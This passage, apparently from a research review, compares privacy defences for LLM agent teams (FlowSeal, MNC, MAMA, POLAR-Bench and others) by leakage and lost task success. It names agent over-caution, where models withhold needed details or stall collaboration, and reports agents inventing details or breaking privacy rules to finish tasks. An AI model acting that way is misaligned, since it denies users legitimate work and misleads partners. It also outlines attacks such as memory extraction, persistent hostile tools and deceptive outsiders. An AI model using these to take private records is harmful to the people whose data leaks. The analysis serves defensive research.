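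1. The clinic has registered her sensitive records beforehand, with their owner, category, text and permitted recipients. Software can fill in some of this from e-mail senders or existing access lists.
2. Whenever the agent reads something, the interceptor looks for registered records in it. A summary of two records inherits the restrictions of both.
3. When the agent tries to edit the document, the interceptor works out where the text is going. It lets writes to trusted destinations through, blocks writes to blacklisted ones and examines the rest.
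4. A separate model compares the proposed text with the records that this recipient may not see. It answers "safe" or "blocked" and gives no reasons, because reasons might reveal the records.
5. If the answer is "blocked", the agent can ask the data's owner for consent or rewrite the text.

The release rule for content c and destination d is:

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE

Either the destination must be cleared for data as sensitive as c, or the separate model must find nothing protected in the message. FlowSeal treats every registered record as already read when the agent starts work, so tracking rarely reduces the number of records to check. When a message is addressed to an unknown recipient, the separate model nearly always compares it with every record that the recipient may not see.

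In the 105 SPR scenarios, FlowSeal cut leakage to 0.5% for the shared-work attack, 2.3% for omission and 2.2% for separate channels. On attacks adapted from two other benchmarks, it leaked 0.5% of items in 378 PrivacyLens scenarios and 3.3% in 571 ConVerse scenarios, which cover travel, property and insurance. The five competing defences ran only on the SPR scenarios.

In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the omission attack extracted 34.7% of sensitive items from an agent using PrivacyChecker and none from one using FlowSeal. PrivacyChecker had accepted a justification that the attacker wrote on the shared page. It also only advises the agent, whereas FlowSeal enforces its decisions, so the difference in results reflects both better judgement and enforcement.

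The low leak rates partly reflect caution. In the main tests, the data's owner never gave consent, so sharing nothing was always the right choice. When the owner was willing to consent and the request was legitimate, FlowSeal released 32.7% of the requested items, while the four rivals in that test released 61.0% to 85.6%.

### What FlowSeal's guarantee assumes

The paper proves that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorized outsider unless the separate language model wrongly answers "safe". That model has to decide the hardest question, which is whether a paraphrase reveals the record. It doesn't see the conversation, which removes much of the attacker's influence, but it reads text that the attacker persuaded the agent to write.

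The proof also covers only registered records. In one ConVerse run, the agent disclosed an unregistered health detail, and the interceptor let it through. The threat model assumes that the tools and the agent are honest, and it excludes hidden instructions. The FlowSeal paper suggests leaving hidden instructions to other filters and more resistant models.

They also tested FlowSeal with parts removed, using the shared-work attack.

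| Version | Items leaked |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% |
| No privacy instructions for the agent | 8.8% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% |
| Separate model approves everything | 24.9% |
| Separate model refuses everything | 1.3% |

Leakage rose from 0.5% to 8.8% without the agent's instructions, although the developers describe them as not critical to security. The 8.8% figure is a better guide to how well the interceptor works when the agent does not cooperate. The leaks in the last row are odd, since refusing every write to an unknown recipient should have stopped them all. Either the model that scored the runs made mistakes or some data left by a route that the check did not cover.

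Allowing rewrites gives the agent more chances to get a disclosure through. In one recorded run, the separate model approved a vaguer version when the agent asked in advance, then blocked it when the agent tried to post it. If the model missed 2% of disclosures and its errors were independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 18%.

FIDES checks labels in ordinary code before every tool call, so *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* is wrong to dismiss it as leaving policy enforcement to the language model. FlowSeal's developers did not test the two systems against each other. FIDES can stop an action prompted by a hidden instruction, while FlowSeal can catch a paraphrase without restricting everything the agent writes.

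### Extracting records from memory

An attacker may also target an agent's stored data. Many agents save past requests and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could exploit this retrieval to extract other people's requests in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*. Their attack, MEXTRA, only requires the ability to send queries.

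With 200 requests in memory, 30 attack queries extracted 50 requests from an agent that handles health records and 26 from a shopping agent. Both agents ran on GPT-4o. The health records agent retrieved four stored requests per query, and the shopping agent retrieved three. More than 80% of attacks obtained everything the agent had retrieved, so retrieving fewer requests limits how many an attacker can extract.

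The search method also affected how many requests were extracted. The health agent matched requests by their spelling, and when Wang and colleagues switched it to a search by meaning, the number extracted fell from 50 to 20. They also conclude that larger memories are riskier. As the health agent's memory grew from 50 to 500 requests, the number extracted did rise, from 31 to 59, but the share extracted fell from 62% to 12%.

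An attacker who knew how the search worked could use 50 queries to make a shopping agent that searched by meaning retrieve 84 different requests, compared with 35 without that knowledge. The agent did not reveal all the requests it retrieved.

MEXTRA ran on single agents that stored all users' requests together, with no access control. A permission check before the search, as in MAP-Graph, would have prevented the attacker from retrieving other users' requests. The check would not help if the attacker controlled a tool that the victim's own agent uses. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes SPORE, an attack in which a hostile tool keeps its influence over an agent across sessions. Despite memory isolation, it extracted up to 80.0% of records with no limit on the number of user interactions that could trigger it, and 47.0% with only 20. The agent had permission to read the records, so a read-access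 rule could not stop it from passing them to the tool.

### Keeping an attacker several steps away

The connections between agents in a team affect what a hostile member can learn. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Topology Matters* with a framework called MAMA. One agent held a private document, another tried to obtain its contents, and the rest cooperated normally. Teams of four to six agents exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, and each agent saw only its neighbours' replies. The 25 tasks contained 104 private items, and each set-up ran three times.

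The table gives the average share of private items that the attacker recovered in teams of six.

| Connections | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Hub with an outer ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Hub only | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
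| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model affects leakage more than the pattern of connections between agents, although they call the pattern the dominant factor. GPT-4o leaked less with every agent connected than Llama did in a chain. For the two GPT models, the differences between patterns are also too small compared with the variation between repeated runs to rank the patterns.

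For Llama, a chain helps mainly because it allows more distance between the attacker and the private document. With the document at one end of the chain, the attacker recovered 21.8% of items from one step away, 13.5% from two, 6.4% from three and 1.3% from five. Neighbours in the chain leaked about as much as pairs in the fully connected team.

This supports placing an outside company's agent several steps from the one that reads patient records. The benefit could disappear if the agents share memory. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's LangGraph tests, where later agents could read a shared state, distance gave no protection.

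MAMA's attacker was fairly mild. Liu and colleagues told the attacking model that it needed the information for its task, because it often refused when a prompt openly told it to steal data. They did not test any filter or access rule against this attacker.

### Which defences have faced an informed attacker

An attacker who knows a defence can look for what it misses. Few of the published tests include one.

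| Defence | Opposition in its tests | Attack designed around the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| SPR prompts | Automated search for attacks | Yes |
| OCELOT | Experts trying to get data past its rules | Yes, during development |
| FlowSeal | Deceptive outsiders | No |
| FIDES | AgentDojo's hidden instructions | No |
| AirGapAgent | An outsider with a false pretext | No |
| Maris | One hostile agent | No |
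| AgentLeak interceptor | Attacks in two thirds of scenarios | No |
| RECONS | None, ordinary over-sharing | No |
| PrivacyChecker and Privasis, in PiSAs | None, ordinary over-sharing | No |

The SPR prompts leaked less than 4% of items under attacks designed against them, but up to 76% under a different kind of attack. The defences in the other rows may also leak more under attacks they haven't been tested against. FlowSeal has been tested against the new attacks, but its developers designed those attacks to defeat prompts, not FlowSeal. The developers acknowledge that an attacker might split one fact across several writes that each look harmless, and they have not tested this.

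Rules in code have an advantage against a hostile agent or tool, because a label check returns the same result however persuasive the request is. An informed attacker would have to look for a missing label, an unguarded route or a mistake by the model that approves releases. A fair test of Maris and FIDES would let the attacker read the rules and control a tool. For FlowSeal and RECONS, it would also let the attacker try many rewordings of the same fact, since both depend on recognizing private content.

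## How much task success do the defences cost?

A defence can always stop more leaks by letting agents share less, but agents that share too little can't do their jobs. El Yagoubi and colleagues reported two very different drops in task success. With their interceptor, it fell 4.7 percentage points, from 78.6% to 73.9%. In the 50 scenarios where agents could share no sensitive data, it fell to between 35% and 65%.

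The figures are compatible, because the interceptor let through the fields allowed in each channel and the stricter setting let through none. But the stricter test is hard to use because El Yagoubi and colleagues do not name the model, report how often the agents succeeded without the restriction, or explain what the range covers. If the agents in that test also succeeded 78.6% of the time without the restriction, the loss was between 14 and 44 percentage points. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite the result as a loss of 30 to 65 points, which the original does not support.

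### What a 4.7-point loss buys

The interceptor's results are easier to weigh as counts per 1,000 tasks.

| Outcome | Without interceptor | With interceptor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an internal leak | 315 | 24 | 291 fewer |
| Completed tasks | 786 | 739 | 47 fewer |

The interceptor prevented about six leaking runs for each task it caused to fail. It is worth using if a failed task does less than six times as much harm as a leaking run. However, the test was small, and the ratio is three to one at the less favourable end of both confidence intervals.

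If a receptionist at Helen Marsh's clinic can finish a failed booking in five minutes, the 47 extra failures would take about four hours of staff time per 1,000 bookings. That is a small amount of work to keep diagnoses away from agents that don't need them. But if the clinic already secures its logs and deletes them quickly, most of the 291 leaks might have harmed nobody. And if a booking fails without anyone noticing, a patient may miss an appointment, which is much worse than losing five minutes of staff time.

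El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that a loss of about 5% in task success is probably acceptable in healthcare but could be commercially prohibitive for consumer assistants. The industry may matter less than whether someone notices the failures and can fix them. Most of the lost tasks involved legitimate sharing, so a developer could also look for those tasks and write better rules for them.

### The privacy-utility frontier

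*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* expresses the aim of a defence as a minimum with a condition attached:

minimize Disc(O, R) subject to Util(O) ≥ γ

Disc measures how much the agent's outputs O disclose about the protected records R. Util measures how well the agent completes legitimate work, and γ is its lowest acceptable level. A defence that blocks everything fails the condition Util ≥ γ. So does a model that leaks little only because it avoids its tools, a problem that *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) points out.

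The best defence may differ for each value of γ. These best defences form the privacy-utility frontier, where reducing leakage further means losing some task success. A single percentage describes the distance between two points, so it depends on which two the researchers chose.

Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) built *CalBench*, a benchmark in which five agents with private calendars must schedule a series of meetings. They tested language models and ordinary programs that follow fixed rules about what to reveal. The table covers 45 tasks in which moving any errand carried the same penalty. Disclosure measures how far observers' beliefs about each calendar slot move from 50/50, so becoming certain about one slot adds 0.5.

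| Program | What each agent sends | Disclosure | Meetings scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM, set for good schedules | A broad set of scored offers | 25.05 | 100% |
| IMAP | The cost of using every slot | 12.40 | 100% |
| SD-MAP | The status of proposed slots | 0.12 | 62.2% |
| DSM, set for privacy | A narrow set of offers | 0.00 | 45.8% |

The second program discloses half as much as the first and schedules no fewer meetings. The third removes nearly all the remaining disclosure, but its rate of scheduled meetings is 38 points lower than the second's. The programs also use different scheduling methods, so disclosure may not explain the whole gap. SD-MAP needed 7.5 messages per meeting, compared with two for IMAP.

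### Tightening one system's budget

*MNC* measures the trade-off between leakage and task success in a single system by varying its disclosure budget. The researchers ran 600 trials across three small models at each budget. Leakage is again the attacker's extra accuracy.

| Budget | Task success | Leakage | Runs in which the system sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
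| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 gains almost eight points of task success for each added point of leakage. Between 0.5 and 1.0, the gain is only about 1.5 points. Doubling the budget again, to 2.0, adds leakage without improving task success. Most of the loss at low budgets seems to come from the system withholding messages entirely, since it did so in a quarter of runs at the tightest setting.

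The researchers chose a budget of 0.5 as the balanced setting. But in their main test, the history-aware version, which has such a budget, completed only 47.3% of tasks, with leakage of 2.6 points. A different budget cannot explain both figures, because the success rate would put it between 0.1 and 0.2, while the leakage would put it between 0.2 and 0.5.

The two set-ups probably differed. In the budget test, the system passed 7.8% of runs to a trusted broker at the 0.5 setting, whereas the history-aware version in the main test never used a broker. The broker could explain the higher success rate in the budget test, but it should also have reduced leakage, which was higher. The paper's main text does not explain the difference.

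Because of this difference, the budget appears to lower task success by 9.4 points in the main test and 1.9 in the budget test, compared with the basic version's 56.7%. At the balanced setting, it also doesn't improve privacy, because the basic version leaked the same 3.5 points without a budget.

### Three sources of cost

A defence can make a task fail in three ways, each with its own remedy.

| Source of the failure | In the clinic | Remedy |
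|---|---|---|
| The task needs the private fact | The insurer asks for a diagnosis code | Permission, or a trusted service that uses the fact |
| The defence removes something harmless | A filter masks the name of Dr. Parkinson as a disease | More accurate detection or clearer rules |
| The agents cannot work with the reduced message | The messaging agent receives PHONE_1 and asks for the real number | Better message formats or more capable agents |

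Most test results include only the total loss in task success, so a developer who sees a ten-point loss can't tell whether to relax the rules, improve the filter or change the agents.

### When the task needs the private fact

*MNC* isolates this loss of task success with 400 cases in which the recipient needs evidence derived from private data. In some of these cases, a short message giving only the result is not enough.

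| Policy | Task success | Cases exposing forbidden information | System sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sharing | 86.5% | 58.4% | 1.5% |
| Reference monitor alone | 82.8% | 49.2% | 3.5% |
| Fixed short receipt | 69.2% | 12.6% | 18.2% |
| MNC | 68.4% | 4.2% | 22.8% |
| MNC with a budget | 64.1% | 2.9% | 28.3% |
| MNC with a budget and a broker | 80.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

The basic version of MNC lost 18.1 points compared with raw sharing, although it had gained 19.4 points in the main test. Quoting either number as MNC's general effect on task success would mislead developers with the other kind of task.

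The broker took over in 41.6% of cases and recovered most of the lost task success, leaving a gap of 6.1 points. But adding a broker lowered success in the main test, so it is worth using mainly when the agents cannot finish without private evidence. The broker also has to see that evidence, so the clinic would need to trust and secure one more component.

### When the defence withholds too much

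*POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much useful information models withhold along with private information. A trusted agent has a document, a task and a privacy policy. It talks to an outside model that requests both the details the task needs and the details the policy protects. The benchmark has 7,852 samples in ten fields, including medicine, recruitment and travel.

Llama 3.3 70B withheld 98.3% of the protected details but shared only 74.7% of the necessary ones. GLM-5.1's privacy and utility scores averaged 94.6, so it must have shared at least 89.2% of the necessary details. Zheng and colleagues report that current frontier models withheld over 99% of protected details, and conclude that the trade-off between privacy and utility is not fundamental. Llama therefore lost much of its utility by withholding details unnecessarily.

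Models with greater general ability protected privacy better but did not reliably share more of the necessary details. Across 20 models, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of 0.75 with privacy and −0.29 with sharing necessary details. The confidence interval for the second correlation includes zero.

PrivacyChecker, which makes an agent judge each flow of information before replying, had little effect on task success. With the small model Ministral-3-3B, the share of protected details withheld rose from 48.3% to 75.8%, while the share of necessary details provided fell from 82.3% to 79.6%. With two other models, the share of protected details withheld rose by 6 and 10 points, and the share of necessary details provided rose slightly.

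These results may not carry over to task completion, because the benchmark counts the details shared and doesn't check whether anyone could finish the task. It also relies on text matching, so a paraphrase can make an agent look less helpful or more private than it was. When Zheng and colleagues used similar matching to check their documents, it missed "requiring manual review" because the search phrase was "requires manual review".

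Teams of agents in PiSAs were also too cautious when given a strict privacy instruction, so they gathered far fewer of the facts they needed.

### When agents cannot use what remains

*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents from different organizations that have to produce something together, such as a schedule or a rulebook. Each agent has private memories and explicit rules about what it may not reveal. Human reviewers checked 100 scenarios, and the researchers compared each starting model's results with a baseline without privacy rules. A task counts as complete only if the agents meet every requirement.

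| Model that starts the conversation | Tasks completed: no privacy rules | With rules | Completed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 18.5% |

With the rules in place, task success was about ten points lower for each of the two stronger models but higher for the two weaker ones. The choice of partner may explain this. Llama completed 55% of tasks with GPT-5.1 as its partner and only 19% with another copy of itself. Park and colleagues describe the baseline in one place as collaboration without privacy rules and in another as the starting agent's standalone performance. If the baseline did not include the same partners, the differences in the table do not measure the effect of the rules alone.

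The last column measures useful work better because it excludes tasks that agents completed by breaking the rules. About 60% of Qwen's completed tasks involved a violation, compared with 24% of GPT-5.1's.

Park and colleagues also looked at how collaborations went wrong. In about 35% of a sample of cases, an agent was so vague or withheld so much that its partner kept asking for clarification. One agent had to mask only the port number in a database address but also masked harmless parts of it, which hindered the collaboration.

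Invented details accounted for 41% of the task failures in the sample. One agent had to describe a location in general terms but instead gave a different street and the opposite direction. An invented detail is worse than a refusal because the partner may act on it. Asking the agents to reason step by step about privacy did not consistently help.

Structured messages, such as those in Maris, can avoid some of these problems. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (2026) reports complete protocol success on its AgentLeak and LangGraph cases, but protocol success does not necessarily mean that the agents finished the user's task.

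The same paper describes how searching for the safest message can itself leak information. Suppose Helen Marsh's calendar agent normally proposes a time but sends "ask again later" whenever she has treatment. Each message alone is harmless, but the choice between them reveals something about her health. The paper's system is designed so that this choice does not depend on the private facts.

### Negotiations that depend on private facts

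In some tasks, the parties disagree because of their private facts. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 negotiations for three to seven agents. In one, a solar company wants a power project finished within 24 months because it will otherwise lose its funding, but its agent must keep that reason private. Every task can be solved if the agents know one another's private facts. Gupta and colleagues point out that the tasks are designed so that withholding those facts blocks agreement.

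The agents had up to ten rounds to agree on one proposal. In one setting, a prompt listed the items each agent had to keep private. In the other, the agents had to work out for themselves which items to keep private. The leakage figures include hints as well as full disclosures.

| Model | Private items leaked: no list | With list | Agreements: no list | With list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.3% | Not reported |
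| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 13.5% | 9.2% |

The paper's abstract says that GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% even when told not to, but the results give 25.0% for that setting.

Juneja and colleagues also scored the last proposal in each negotiation by how many requirements it met. They report that models which leaked more tended to score higher, and interpret this as a trade-off between privacy and task success. But GPT-5 generally had the highest scores and leaked the least. We also can't tell from a comparison of five models how any one model's score would change if it shared less.

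There was also no test in which the agents could share everything, so we don't know how many agreements privacy prevented. Privacy may not be the cause of every failure. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) notes that a model that receives everything another agent knows may still not reach the right answer.

The agreement rates may come from fewer than 200 tasks. Four of the five nonzero rates don't match a whole number of agreements out of 200, but all four match a whole number out of 76. If the sample was 76, Gemini's agents reached six agreements without the list and five with it, a difference far too small to measure how much the list reduces task success.

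### A cost that success rates miss

*CalBench* found that when language models withhold information, the outcome can be unfair even if the task succeeds. Each task had five agents and five meetings, with three agents attending each meeting. In half of the 90 tasks, some errands were much harder to move than others. The prompt told agents not to share their exact costs but let them say that a change was difficult.

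In those tasks, the seven models scheduled between 77% and 84% of their meetings. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little about its calendar, but it mentioned its costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues audited, compared with 29.2% for other models. It also divided inconvenience the most unevenly. If Helen Marsh's agent never says that an appointment is hard to move, the group may ask her to move it when a colleague could easily have rescheduled a haircut instead.

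This unfairness was avoidable, since Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less about its calendar and had the most even division. None of the models disclosed the private reasons for appointments, which the task did not require. However, the models played in mixed groups, so each model's results also depended on its teammates.

### The results side by side

In the table, each arrow points from the less protected setting to the more protected one. A question mark means the researchers did not report a comparable starting figure.

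| Test | Model | Task | Defence | Leakage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Not given | Workflows in four fields | Interceptor | 31.5% → 2.4% of runs | 78.6% → 73.9% |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Not given | 50 strict scenarios | No sensitive sharing | Not given | ? → 35–65% |
| Maris | GPT-4o-mini | Patient outreach and travel | Typed messages and rules | 75–100% → 0% of tasks | ? → 100% |
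| MAP-Graph | Qwen2.5-7B | Synthetic team tasks | Memory permissions | 100% → 0% of forbidden reads | 96.0% → 95.0% |
| *MNC* | Three small models | Negotiation | MNC | 32.6 → 3.5 points | 37.3% → 56.7% |
| *MNC* | Three small models | Negotiation | Budget cut from 1.0 to 0.1 | 4.8 → 1.2 points | 56.7% → 42.1% |
| *MNC* | Not given | Private evidence needed | MNC | 58.4% → 4.2% of cases | 86.5% → 68.4% |
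| *MNC* | Not given | Private evidence needed | MNC, budget and broker | 58.4% → 1.6% of cases | 86.5% → 80.4% |
| Juneja and colleagues | GPT-4 | Negotiation | List of private items | 61.4% → 56.0% of items | 13.5% → 9.2% |
| Juneja and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Negotiation | List of private items | 56.0% → 50.7% of items | 7.9% → 6.6% |
| Park and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Joint documents | Privacy rules in prompt | ? → 26.0% of runs | 81.8% → 71.3% |
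| Park and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Joint documents | Privacy rules in prompt | ? → 29.0% of runs | 51.0% → 41.3% |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Joint documents | Privacy rules in prompt | ? → 32.5% of runs | 31.8% → 33.3% |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Joint documents | Privacy rules in prompt | ? → 30.5% of runs | 39.3% → 46.3% |
| Zou and colleagues | None, fixed programs | Scheduling | SD-MAP in place of IMAP | 12.40 → 0.12 slot units | 100% → 62.2% |
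| Zheng and colleagues | Ministral-3-3B | Answering an outsider | PrivacyChecker | 51.7% → 24.2% of details | 82.3% → 79.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Apertus-70B | Answering an outsider | PrivacyChecker | 42.2% → 36.3% of details | 82.4% → 83.9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | SmolLM3-3B | Answering an outsider | PrivacyChecker | 53.7% → 43.5% of details | 78.1% → 78.5% |

The safest comparison is between two figures joined by an arrow. The three PrivacyChecker rows can also be compared with each other, and so can the two MNC rows on tasks that need private evidence. The four PAC-BENCH rows share the same scenarios, but the doubt about the baseline affects them all.

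Success rates from different benchmarks are not comparable, because "success" means an agreement in MAGPIE, a scheduled meeting in CalBench and a shared detail in POLAR-Bench. Even the same scenarios can give very different rates. Small models that shared everything completed 37.3% of the MAGPIE tasks by *MNC*'s scoring, whereas GPT-5's agents reached agreement in 5.3% by the original scoring.

### An experiment that would measure the cost

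A useful experiment would run the same tasks and the same current model under four conditions, changing one thing at a time.

| Condition | What the recipient gets | What the fall from the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| Free sharing | Everything the sender chooses to send | Not applicable |
| Messages written by people | Every permitted fact, stated clearly | The task needs a private fact |
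| Masking from a correct list | The agent's own message without the forbidden fields | Agents cannot use the reduced message |
| Real filter | Whatever the filter lets through | The filter removes something harmless |

The three differences add up to the total loss in task success. Any of them could be negative, since clear messages might help agents more than the missing facts hurt them. The experiment should include tasks that need private facts and tasks that don't, and report the two groups separately. It should also count tasks completed without a leak, and distinguish refusals from wrong answers that nobody noticed.

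A follow-up test would have to be much larger than the interceptor test, which used 120 scenarios and measured a loss of 4.7 points, plus or minus 3.5. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a similar test would need almost 1,500 scenarios to reduce it to one point. Repeating the real-filter condition at several levels of strictness would then show whether a developer could get most of the privacy with only a small part of the loss in task success.
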